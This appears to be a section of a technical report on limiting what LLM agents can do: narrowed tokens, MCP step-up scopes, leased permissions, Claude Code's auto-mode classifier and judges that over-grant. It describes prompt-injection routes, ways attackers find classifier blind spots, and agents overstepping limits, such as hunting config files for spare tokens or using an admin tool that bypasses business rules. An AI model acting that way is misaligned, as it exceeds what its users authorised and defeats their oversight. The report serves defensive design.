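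Designers disagree about whether a refusal should include a reason. Caper gives one so that the agent can look for a safer route. *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic error, on the grounds that a detailed reason helps a compromised agent find the policy's limits and work around them. The better choice probably depends on how firm the policy is. Knowing a fixed rule such as "this repository only" does not help an attacker much, but when a classifier makes the decision, each explained refusal is a hint about how to word the next attempt.

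### Narrowing the credential

Hiding a tool or blocking a call does not change the token itself, which GitHub would still accept for everything. A script on the same machine that used the token directly would bypass both the tool list and the monitor.

The system can give the agent a narrower token instead. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, GitHub can already issue applications tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If a token only allows reading the issues of one repository, GitHub itself rejects any other request made with it, even if an attacker has misled the agent. Macaroons could restrict a credential further if the service supported them.

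A misled agent can still do anything the token allows until the token expires. A token for repairing a failing build has to permit code changes, so it also permits harmful ones. GitHub cannot determine which task a change belongs to.

Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off across six possible positions for a check. A check near the resource is harder to bypass than one near the model, but it has less information about the task, often only the identity of the credential's holder. They therefore recommend layering several checks. For the GitHub task, that could mean two visible tools, a monitor that compares the repository name with the request, and a token for that repository.

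### Filtering what comes back

Before the model reads a tool's result, the system can also remove data that the task doesn't need, or check for text that resembles an instruction.

Even an agent with a fixed plan needs its data checked during the task. If the plan is to summarize a company report from the web and email the summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can get a malicious message into the email. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend checking data when it arrives and before it goes out.

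False information is much harder to filter than an instruction. In request C ("Deal with what the caterer's email asks for"), a filter might remove a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, but it couldn't tell a forged invoice with the wrong account number from a real one, because real invoices have account numbers too. Filtering makes outside text less likely to mislead the agent, but it doesn't limit the damage if the agent is misled.

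### What the agent can actually cause

The permissions that a system grants and the things an agent can bring about are often different. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* defines effective authority as every operation that the agent can cause on any resource, whether directly or through a credential or a tool server within its reach. If $G_t$ is the grant at time $t$ and $E_t$ is the effective authority, enforcement should ensure that

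$$E_t \subseteq G_t$$

In practice $E_t$ is often larger, for several reasons:

- The server that runs the tools may keep a broad token. The agent has two read-only permissions on paper, but a flaw in the server could expose all the user's repositories.
- Other credentials may be lying around. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. No attacker was involved.
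- A permitted command can start other programs, as in Wu and colleagues' example.

The usual standards only partly cover enforcing the grant. MCP's authorization rules, for instance, don't apply to the common type of tool server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment. MCP does require remote servers to accept only tokens issued for them, and it forbids them from passing those tokens on to another service.

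Noyan's classifier and role ceilings removed 84.4% of an agent's weighted permissions, but that figure describes only the grant. If the tools behind the agent kept their broad credentials, the harm a misled agent could cause would fall by less.

### Asking for more scope under MCP

A grant that fits the original request may turn out to be too small for the task. MCP has a procedure for extending it, called step-up authorization, which many agents could use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP.

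The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version of July 28, describes the procedure in terms of OAuth scopes. Suppose the agent's token only has the scope for reading files:

1. The agent tries to write a file.
2. The server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error that lists all the scopes this operation needs.
3. The application adds these to the scopes it requested earlier and asks the authorization server for a new token. The authorization server may ask the user.
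4. The application repeats the call with the new token. After a few failures, it treats the refusal as permanent.

If $S_k$ is the set of scopes requested so far and $R_k$ is the set in the error message, then the next request is for

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup R_k$$

The set of scopes can grow but never shrink, because a token with only the writing scope would leave the agent unable to read. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents the rule as useful for long tasks that need more privileges along the way. But the procedure does not remove the writing scope once the agent has finished writing. *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends scopes that expire and that are narrower from the start, such as permission to write only to certain branches of a repository.

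How fast the agent's set of permissions grows depends on the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises starting with a few low-risk scopes. When the agent needs more, the server may ask for only the missing scopes, add related ones, or include whatever the agent might need soon. The guide also warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, so the server's developers have to decide which extra scopes are justified. If the server names no scopes at the start, the application requests every scope the server advertises, which could be every scope it supports.

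The server's error message shows which permissions a call requires, but not whether the task needs that call. If an injected instruction makes the agent attempt a bank transfer, the server will correctly report that a transfer scope is missing. The agent's request for that scope will look just like one from a legitimate task, and whoever approves it has to tell them apart. This process also depends on the server using MCP authorization, which is optional.

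### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, would make extra permissions temporary and charge the agent for holding them. It has five parts:

- The baseline is what the agent holds at all times, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most that the agent may hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids some actions and combinations outright, including all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.
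- A lease limits how long the agent keeps each extra permission. In the example settings, the limit is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget drains while the agent holds extra permissions and refills at a steady rate. If it reaches zero, the agent returns to its baseline.

The cost per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where the sum runs over the extra permissions. The weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session approaches the ceiling. It is 1.5 when one of the three Rule of Two properties is present and 3 when two are. The surcharge $h_g$ discourages repeated requests. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds up to 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes.

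In the main example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline permissions already let it read the repository's issues, which outsiders can write, so it has one Rule of Two property from the start.

1. At minute 40, the agent leases read access to the code, which costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units per minute.
2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and leases write access. The ability to change a public repository is a second property, so $s$ becomes 3. The earlier request was six minutes ago, which gives a surcharge of $1 + 0.25 \times 2^{-6/30} \approx 1.22$. The new rate is $3 \times (1 + 1.22 \times 3) \approx 14$ units per minute.
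3. At minute 52, it has saved the repair and releases both permissions.

The total is

$$6 \times 1.5 + 6 \times 14 = 93 \text{ units}$$

If the agent had requested both permissions at minute 40 and kept them for 20 minutes, the cost would have been $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units per minute, or 240 units in total. The agent would also have held write access for 20 minutes instead of six.

The same formula shows where the saving comes from, assuming that the repair takes equally long either way:

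| | Releases at minute 52 | Keeps access until minute 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads first, then requests write access | 93 | 204 |
| Requests both at the start | 144 | 240 |

Releasing early saves more than reading first. The surcharge even slightly disadvantages the careful agent, since it accounts for about 12 of the 93 units.

These figures come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. The researchers report no working system or test with a real agent, and it is not known whether agents would respond to such prices. An agent in the example would have little reason to, because even the expensive plan would leave 460 units in a budget that holds 600 and refills by 5 per minute. A developer would have to instruct or train the agent to prefer cheaper plans. The researchers propose comparing agents that only see the prices with agents that also face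 an enforced budget.

A second simulation covers an attack like the one on GitHub. While summarizing public issues, the agent follows an injected instruction and requests read access to one private repository after another. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish anything, because the session already combines untrusted text with private data. The budget is much less effective. Before it runs out, the agent gets access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to read them. The researchers acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend that the ceiling or a separate approval cover any permission whose misuse is irreversible.

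The enforced limits hold even if the agent ignores every price, provided that every route to a resource passes through the component that issues credentials. Neither the budget nor the ceiling would limit access through a token forgotten in a tool server.

### Approval fatigue

In the simulated attack, when the agent's remaining budget doesn't cover the ninth private repository, the owner gets a single request that grows to cover 22 private repositories. Asking a person is the other main way to extend a grant, and has been the usual one for coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command.

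As mentioned earlier, users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. People who see one harmless prompt after another tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users paid more attention to less frequent questions. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time.

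In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, if people miss close to 86% of dangerous actions, the earlier formula for when to ask gives a very narrow range in which a prompt is worth the interruption.

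A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Frequent prompts can therefore lead users to bypass them, which leaves an agent with more access than it would have if the system asked less often.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second language model that reviews actions before they run. An action passes through up to three checks:

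1. Read-only tools on a fixed list, and actions that the user's own rules allow, go ahead. Auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to permit almost any program.
2. File edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says block, it considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning.

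The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results because they could contain injected instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Because of this protection, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts from outside the conversation, such as whether some code is going to a public repository.

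Unlike a prior judge, which sees only the request, auto mode reviews each action the agent proposes. But it doesn't narrow the agent's credentials beforehand, so any action it wrongly allows runs with the session's full access. A company could use both a prior grant to limit what the agent can reach and a classifier to review how the agent uses that access.

If the office assistant had such a classifier, the classifier would see only two parts of request C: the instruction to deal with the caterer's email and the proposed payment. It would not see the email itself. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so it would probably block the payment, genuine or not, and the assistant would have to ask the user.

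### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured errors in both directions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

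In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same difficulty arises when a prior judge must decide how much a short request permits.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested this weakness with 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the target or the acceptable risk. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ordinary work contains fewer vague requests, so these rates don't contradict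 Anthropic's. But they suggest that auto mode is least reliable for vague requests, and that an agent can get around a check on shell commands by editing a file instead.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got past it 12% of the time before the changes and 7% afterward.

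Another test that Anthropic commissioned shows little about the classifier because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%. Automatic review made a clear difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own review mode.

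A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. These act as a ceiling only if the classifier recognizes the action. Claude Code's ordinary deny rules, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, are closer to a true ceiling because they block the tools they match in every mode.

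On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a user or administrator chooses another mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

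## How a wrong judgment becomes privilege escalation

Suppose the judge grants {read calendar, pay invoices} for request A ("What meetings do I have on Friday?"). This usually does no harm, but an instruction injected into a calendar invitation could now lead to a payment. Granting only {read calendar} would have made that impossible.

Privilege escalation usually means that somebody gets more authority than they should have. To apply this to a grant, let $U(x)$ be the set of permissions that the person behind request $x$ is entitled to use. The request justifies a permission only if the task needs it and the requester is entitled to it. The escalation is everything else in the grant:

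$$X(x) = G(x) \setminus \bigl(N(x) \cap U(x)\bigr)$$

The set of over-grants for request A, $X(A)$, is {pay invoices}, because that permission is outside $N(A)$. If the system lets a trainee pay a bill, the same permission is an escalation because it is outside $U(x)$.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines escalation differently, as an agent independently taking an action outside its permitted set. This definition works well for a reference monitor, which can compare each call with the set. But it doesn't cover a judge's mistakes, because a wrong grant adds the tool to the permitted set. A payment during request A would count as permitted and wouldn't appear in a log of blocked calls.

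An over-grant can also do harm without an attacker. In one case from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a user asked an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent's first tool failed with a temporary server error, and the agent then switched to an administrative tool that bypasses all business rules, although two ordinary enrollment tools were still available. If the grant had left out the administrative tool, the agent would have had to try one of the ordinary tools or give up.

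### Judges that remove permissions and judges that add them

When $G(x) = J(x) \cap C$, the judge can only remove permissions. Even a judge that allows everything leaves the agent with $C$, the permissions it would have without a judge. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes a system built this way, which treats the user's stated intent as a policy that can "only reduce, never expand" the authority of the agent's credentials.

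Other judges unlock tools that the agent doesn't normally have. If $B$ is the agent's baseline, then

$$G(x) = B \cup J(x)$$

With this rule, a mistake can create authority that nobody held before. If the trainee's assistant normally has five permissions and the judge wrongly unlocks payments, the trainee can pay invoices even though no manager changed the trainee's role. The judge is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it can issue payment rights on the company's behalf and the trainee only has to supply the request.

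A ceiling solves this problem for both kinds of judge. With $G(x) = (B \cup J(x)) \cap C$, the trainee's assistant can't pay invoices, whatever the judge decides. If $B$ lies within $C$, this is equivalent to a judge that removes permissions from $C$ but always leaves $B$. Whether a fixed ceiling limits the judge therefore matters more than whether developers describe it as adding or removing permissions.

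A judge's mistakes can still be harmful within the ceiling. In Noyan's test, the average grant had a weighted access score of 4.85 out of 31, while the average role ceiling scored 22.35. If the classifier failed completely, an agent would have about 4.6 times as much weighted access as when it worked. Noyan also points out that an attacker can wait for a task from a highly privileged user, whose ceiling is higher. For example, a malicious email is more dangerous if the office manager's agent reads it than if the trainee's does.

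### When designers raise the ceiling

One objection is that $C$ may not stay fixed, because a company that trusts its judge may give the assistant permissions it would never have allowed permanently.

The objection is easy to test with numbers. Let $L_0$ be the loss from an attack under the old ceiling, $L_1$ the loss under the higher one, and $m$ the share of attacks that the judge misses. Assume that an attack does no harm if the judge catches it and gets everything under the ceiling if the judge doesn't. The expected loss per attack then changes from $L_0$ to $mL_1$, so the company is less secure than before if

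$$m > \frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

Suppose the assistant could originally only read the calendar and write to colleagues, and an attack caused a loss of 1 unit. The company installs a judge and then adds payments, which raises the possible loss to 100 units. The expected loss per attack is now lower than before only if the judge misses less than 1% of attacks. If it misses 5%, the expected loss is 5 units. At a miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic measured for overeager actions in auto mode, even a sixfold increase in the possible loss would raise the expected loss slightly, to 1.02 units.

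So a fallible judge can make a company less secure. Whether using one is a bad idea depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have turned on payments anyway, the judge reduces the expected loss from 100 units to 5. The company also gets an assistant that can pay its invoices.

Designers may be tempted to raise the ceiling because ceilings seem to contribute little in tests. In Noyan's experiment, adding role ceilings to the classifier removed another 0.2 percentage points. *Trident* reports a similar test with GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject, in which the researchers replaced their handwritten root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and required any change to be permitted by the task policy or approved by the user.

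| | Handwritten root policies | Generic root policies |
|---|---|---|
| Utility under attack | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Attack success, careless approval | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Attack success, careful approval | 0% | 0% |
| Approval requests per attacked run | 0.91 | 1.07 |

These figures count successful attacks but don't measure the damage each could do, so they can make it seem hardly worth the effort for a company to write its own root policy. Under the generic policy, a single careless click by the user can approve a payment to a stranger, which the handwritten policy would block even with the user's approval.

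A ceiling can also be too high by accident. Out of 909 attempted attacks on AgentDojo with the model gpt-oss-120b, only one got past Trident. It made the agent visit a web page, which the root policy for that group of tasks allowed any task to do without approval.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a judge handles 10,000 requests, 10 of which are hostile. It misses 5% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

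| | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,790 | 200 |

On average, one attack gets through for every 20,000 requests, so a company with 10,000 requests a day would have one about every two days. Its staff would also have to deal with 200 wrongly refused requests a day. Someone who reviewed all the refusals would see about 21 legitimate requests for each hostile one, which is likely to cause the same approval fatigue as frequent permission prompts.

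A stricter judge can refuse many more legitimate requests for each additional attack it prevents. Suppose a stricter setting halves the misses but doubles the false alarms. For every 10,000 requests, it prevents an average of 0.25 more attacks and refuses 200 more legitimate requests, or 800 for each additional attack prevented. As with the threshold rule for a single permission, the stricter setting makes sense only if an attack would do more harm than those 800 refusals.

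The miss rate also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 20 attempts, the judge must miss no more than about one in 2,000 hostile requests. Limiting repeated attempts can also help. If the judge misses about 5% of hostile requests, an attacker limited to three attempts has a 14% chance of success.

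### Why attackers do better than chance

The 64% figure is calculated as if each attempt were an independent draw, but attackers choose what they send. A 5% miss rate could mean that the judge misses any given attack 5% of the time, or that it always misses the same 5% of attacks and catches the rest. A test that tries each attack once can't distinguish these two cases.

Let $m(a)$ be the probability that the judge misses attack $a$. A test of the judge measures the average of $m(a)$ over the attacks the researchers included, while an attacker looks for the attack with the highest $m(a)$. If the judge always misses that attack, it works every time, including at any other company that uses the same judge in the same way. Attacks adapted to a particular defense generally succeed more often than the standard attacks researchers use to test it.

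Attempts that aren't independent can also favor the defender. If an attacker's 20 attempts all share a feature that the judge detects, all 20 may fail. So the true chance of success could be well below 64% for an unskilled attacker and close to 100% for a skilled one.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they are similar models that tend to miss the same attacks, as many as 5% could.

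Random errors do much less damage than errors an attacker chooses, so a system can do well in a test with random errors and still be vulnerable to attack. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe TAS, which samples 200 possible outcomes of each action an agent proposes, scores their risk, and rejects the action if the worst outcomes would exceed what remains of a risk budget for the whole task. To test the effect of scoring mistakes, they made 10% of the scores wrong at random. Average attack success barely rose, from 45.15% to 45.61%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%.

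Pan and colleagues attribute this robustness to sampling, since a few wrong scores among 200 make little difference. But a scorer that misunderstands a kind of action will probably misjudge most of the 200 samples in the same way, so an attacker who finds such an action gains far more than the test suggests.

### What error tables measure

A company would need real error rates to do this arithmetic for its own judge. Pan and colleagues published a table of false positives and false negatives for seven setups, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

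| Setup | Reported false negatives | Reported false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.51% | 43.26% |
| Progent | 46.51% | 37.28% |
| DRIFT | 15.81% | 69.40% |
| Firewalls around the tools | 12.74% | 47.21% |
| GuardAgent | 5.04% | 65.07% |
| AgentSentinel | 4.96% | 89.81% |
| TAS | 3.93% | 36.68% |

Every false-positive figure in the table is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks completed, and every false-negative figure is the attack success rate reported elsewhere in the paper. This makes the first row wrong, because an agent with no defense never flags anything and so should have no false positives and 100% false negatives.

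The table therefore counts any failed task as a false alarm, even if GPT-4o chose the wrong tool. It also counts an attack as caught if the defense missed it but GPT-4o ignored it. The figures are still useful for comparing outcomes. AgentSentinel, for instance, stopped about 95% of attacks, but the agent failed about 90% of its tasks. However, a company could not use the 3.93% for TAS as the miss rate in the calculation above.

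Measuring a judge's errors requires comparing its decisions with correct answers, regardless of what the agent does next. Noyan did this for 100 legitimate tasks but tested no hostile ones, so the results give no estimate of $m$, the number that matters most for security.

### An outsider's words in the request

An attacker can cause an over-grant most directly by influencing the text the judge reads. Noyan's classifier reads a natural-language task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". Noyan nevertheless treats the classifier as trusted and calls this the design's strongest assumption.

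Outside text can reach the description even if the office manager never pastes any into a request. If a program turns incoming emails into tasks, anyone who can email the company can write requests for the assistant.

Better prediction won't solve this. If the description includes an instruction to make a payment, the task it describes needs the payment permission, and even a perfect classifier will grant it. The mistake is in $U(x)$ rather than $N(x)$, because the person who wrote that instruction wasn't entitled to make the payment. The system has to establish who wrote each part of the request before it considers which permissions the request needs.

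### Wrong categories and open defaults

RATION, the system that Du and colleagues built, sorts each request into a category and allows the tools that past runs in that category used. If it picks the wrong category, the agent gets the tools used for a different kind of task. Du and colleagues checked the categories of 100 tasks by hand and found no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. They also assume that the user's request is trustworthy, so the check didn't cover requests written to mislead the system.

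RATION's default for requests that fit no category is a bigger concern. It puts them in a fallback category that allows every available tool and uses the highest thresholds of any category. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, the fallback also covers requests that combine several kinds of banking work. The agent gets the most access for the requests that RATION is least able to classify, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The broad access does keep the agent useful when an unfamiliar but legitimate request needs an unexpected tool.

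A formatting error can have the same effect. If the language model returns a category that doesn't exist, RATION retries once. If the second answer is also invalid, RATION uses the fallback and doesn't extract the limits the user stated. Suppose the office manager writes "pay the florist, but no more than $200". After two invalid answers, the assistant would have access to every tool and no $200 limit. In Du and colleagues' own tests, stated limits accounted for most of RATION's protection.

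If the category is valid but the list of limits isn't, RATION keeps the category's tools and drops the limits. This is a smaller failure, but a payment task would still lose its limit on the payment amount.

The numerical thresholds also weaken during a run, because RATION raises a threshold by half each time the agent reaches it. If the original threshold is nine tool calls, then after $k$ interventions it is

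$$9 \times 1.5^k$$

After six interventions, the threshold is about 102 calls, so an agent that insists on continuing can do so. The list of allowed tools and any limits the user stated still apply.

### Policies that tool results can change

An attacker can influence Progent's judge after the task has started, because Progent's language model reads tool results and proposes new rules. *Trident* tested this with a set of attacks, some of which targeted the component that updates the policy. When the simulated user approved every update, 7.0% of attacks succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.8% with gpt-oss-120b. With no defense, the rates were 12.9% and 62.5%, so Progent still helped, but far less than its AgentDojo results suggest.

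Progent's solver couldn't stop these attacks, because it only determines which updates need approval. Across four models, between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks succeeded without any request that showed the attacker's action, so even careful users had no chance to reject them. Presumably the existing policy, or an update that looked harmless, already allowed the action.

The researchers also measured how much of the 428-character attack reached each system's planning model. With Progent, typically 376 to 400 characters did. Trident's planning models never received a piece longer than 46 characters. Its policy model receives no tool results, so given the same trusted inputs and random choices, it writes the same policy whatever the attacker has written.

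### Permissions left over from earlier requests

A correct grant can turn into an over-grant when the next request arrives. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to pay the florist in the morning, and the permission doesn't expire. When the manager asks about Friday's meetings in the afternoon, the assistant can still make payments. The judge was right both times, but the actual grant is

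$$G(x_2) = \bigl(J(x_1) \cup J(x_2)\bigr) \cap C$$

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that coding agents in commercial use can keep approvals across tasks and sessions, which lets later actions skip an approval they would otherwise need. *Always-On Agents* notes that usually nothing detects when an agent still holds a permission after the original reason for it has ended. Only 72 of the 435 works in that survey deal with what an agent is authorized to do.

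Leftover permissions also make rare mistakes accumulate. Suppose the judge wrongly grants payment permission on 1% of requests, independently each time. If each grant ends with its request, the assistant has that permission unnecessarily on only 1% of requests. If grants never expire, the chance that it has the permission unnecessarily after 100 requests is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

### Undocumented tool inputs

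The judge can also grant unintended permissions when a tool does more than its description lists. For example, a messaging tool's documentation might mention only a recipient and a text, while the server also accepts an undocumented blind-copy field. A judge that allows the tool also allows blind copies, and the grant doesn't show this.

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether agents would guess such inputs. They invented six tools, five of which had risky undocumented inputs, and asked 16 models to do things that the documented inputs couldn't accomplish. The instructions encouraged the models to try anyway in half of the cases and told them to use only documented inputs in the other half.

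The models used a risky undocumented input in six of 768 cases (0.78%). Only three small open models did this, and none of the eight proprietary models did. Agents therefore seem unlikely to escalate this way by accident. But the tests involved no attacker, and an attacker who already knew about an undocumented input wouldn't need the model to guess it.

Alam and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that the model's wording expressed an unsafe intention in 65.95% of cases. For example, a model might claim that code would run outside its protected environment when the call did nothing to make that happen. These cases aren't escalations, because the agent gained no authority. The requests also asked for privileged actions, so some models may only have been repeating the user's words. The false claims could still mislead a user about what the agent did, or mislead a judge that reads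 the agent's explanations.

The reference monitor or the server can block undocumented inputs without making any judgment, by rejecting every input that isn't on a reviewed list.

### Agents that recognize a risk and take it

A company might hope that a capable agent would decline to misuse an unnecessary permission. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that recognizing a risk often didn't stop a model from taking it. They collected 328 simulated runs in which agents had done something risky, then tested nine models on each situation in three ways:

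| What the model had to do | Average success |
|---|---|
| Recognize the risk in a short, general description | over 98% |
| Recognize the risk in the full record of the run | 78.2% |
| Take over just before the risky action and continue safely | 13.3% |

For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks an agent to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. Almost every model could identify this risk from a description, but far fewer acted safely as the agent.

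Tang and colleagues selected situations in which agents had already failed, so the 13.3% figure doesn't describe ordinary work. The newest model they tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, and current models may do much better. Among the tested models, though, more capable ones didn't show a clearly smaller gap between recognizing risks and avoiding them.

The middle figure is more relevant to judges. When the models read a complete record of something risky, they missed the problem about 22% of the time, compared with 5% in the earlier example. Even 22% may be too favorable, because every case in the test was risky. A model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

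Tang and colleagues had one component turn the record into a general description, then used a second copy of the agent's model to criticize each proposed action. With this reviewer, the average share of safe runs across eight models rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. Safety instructions in the agent's own prompt raised it to only 45.3%. The results support keeping the judge separate from the agent, but nearly a third of the reviewed runs were still unsafe, which would be too many for an agent that can make payments.

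### What remains when the classifier fails

Noyan also tested what limits an agent when the classifier isn't working at all. The design includes three fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, which don't depend on the wording of the request:

- An agent that can read the database loses web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read the database loses external email, except in four departments whose work requires both.
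- An agent that can read uploaded files loses web requests in every department.

With the classifier working, the rules had no effect on any of the 100 test tasks, because it never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then removed the classifier, so that each agent held everything its department's role allowed, and applied the rules to those ceilings:

| Department | Ceiling in points | After the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
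|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0% |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0% |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | 0% | 0% |

In each of the three affected departments, the rules removed one high-risk permission, web requests. The engineering role can read the database but can't send external email, so removing web requests closes an important route for getting the data out of the company. An engineering agent still holds 23 points of access, but points understate this gain because they don't measure the danger of combining permissions.

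The rules block many tasks because they are based on what an agent could do rather than what it does. Every role can read uploaded files, so an analyst's agent can't make web requests even if the task involves no uploaded file. Of the 57 tasks that the rules blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair.

Noyan therefore recommends enforcing such rules during the task. The agent would keep both permissions until it used one of them, and the monitor would then block the other. This should avoid nearly all the unnecessary blocking, but Noyan didn't test it. The agent can also still access both credentials, so this approach protects the company only if the agent can't get around the monitor.

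### Containing the error

Limiting the damage from a mistake is often easier than preventing the mistake. In the example with 10,000 requests, half an attack got through on average. If each successful attack causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 50 units. Suppose the company sets a fixed ceiling that allows payments only to suppliers on file, with a maximum of $900, and this reduces the loss per attack to 1 unit. The expected loss is then half a unit. To achieve the same reduction with a better judge, the company would have to cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.05%.

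The ceiling on the agent's permissions must be outside the judge's control. The people who set it should ask whether they could accept an agent that held every permission it allows at once, with no judge. If they couldn't, they are relying on the judge's accuracy.

Restricting access by default limits what the agent can do when the judge fails or can't classify a request. Trident checks each new policy before the task begins and stops the task if repeated attempts don't produce a valid one. RATION could similarly respond to an invalid category by allowing only low-risk reading tools or by asking the user. This would make the agent less convenient to use. If 2% of honest requests fit no category, a company with 10,000 requests a day would have about 200 more interruptions daily.

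Asking users for approval protects them less when they pay less attention to what they approve. *Trident* estimates that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's action, at most 0.6% of attacks on ReplanInject would succeed. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of dangerous commands. At that approval rate, the share of successful attacks would be much closer to the 3.4% to 4.8% that Trident let through when the user approved everything.

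If the judge reads only trusted input, tool results and outside text can't mislead it. For the office assistant, the judge could read what the office manager typed, the company directory and a reviewed list of tools. It would treat any pasted text as outside text. However, only the ceiling stops a dishonest trainee, and request C ("Deal with what the caterer's email asks for") still needs a prepared rule or the office manager's approval.

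Expiry keeps a mistake from affecting later requests. In Trident, an approval covers one exact call, and the agent needs new approval to repeat it. Rules the user adds during a task expire when the task ends. But a payment takes only seconds, so even a grant that lasts one minute needs limits on the amount and the recipient.
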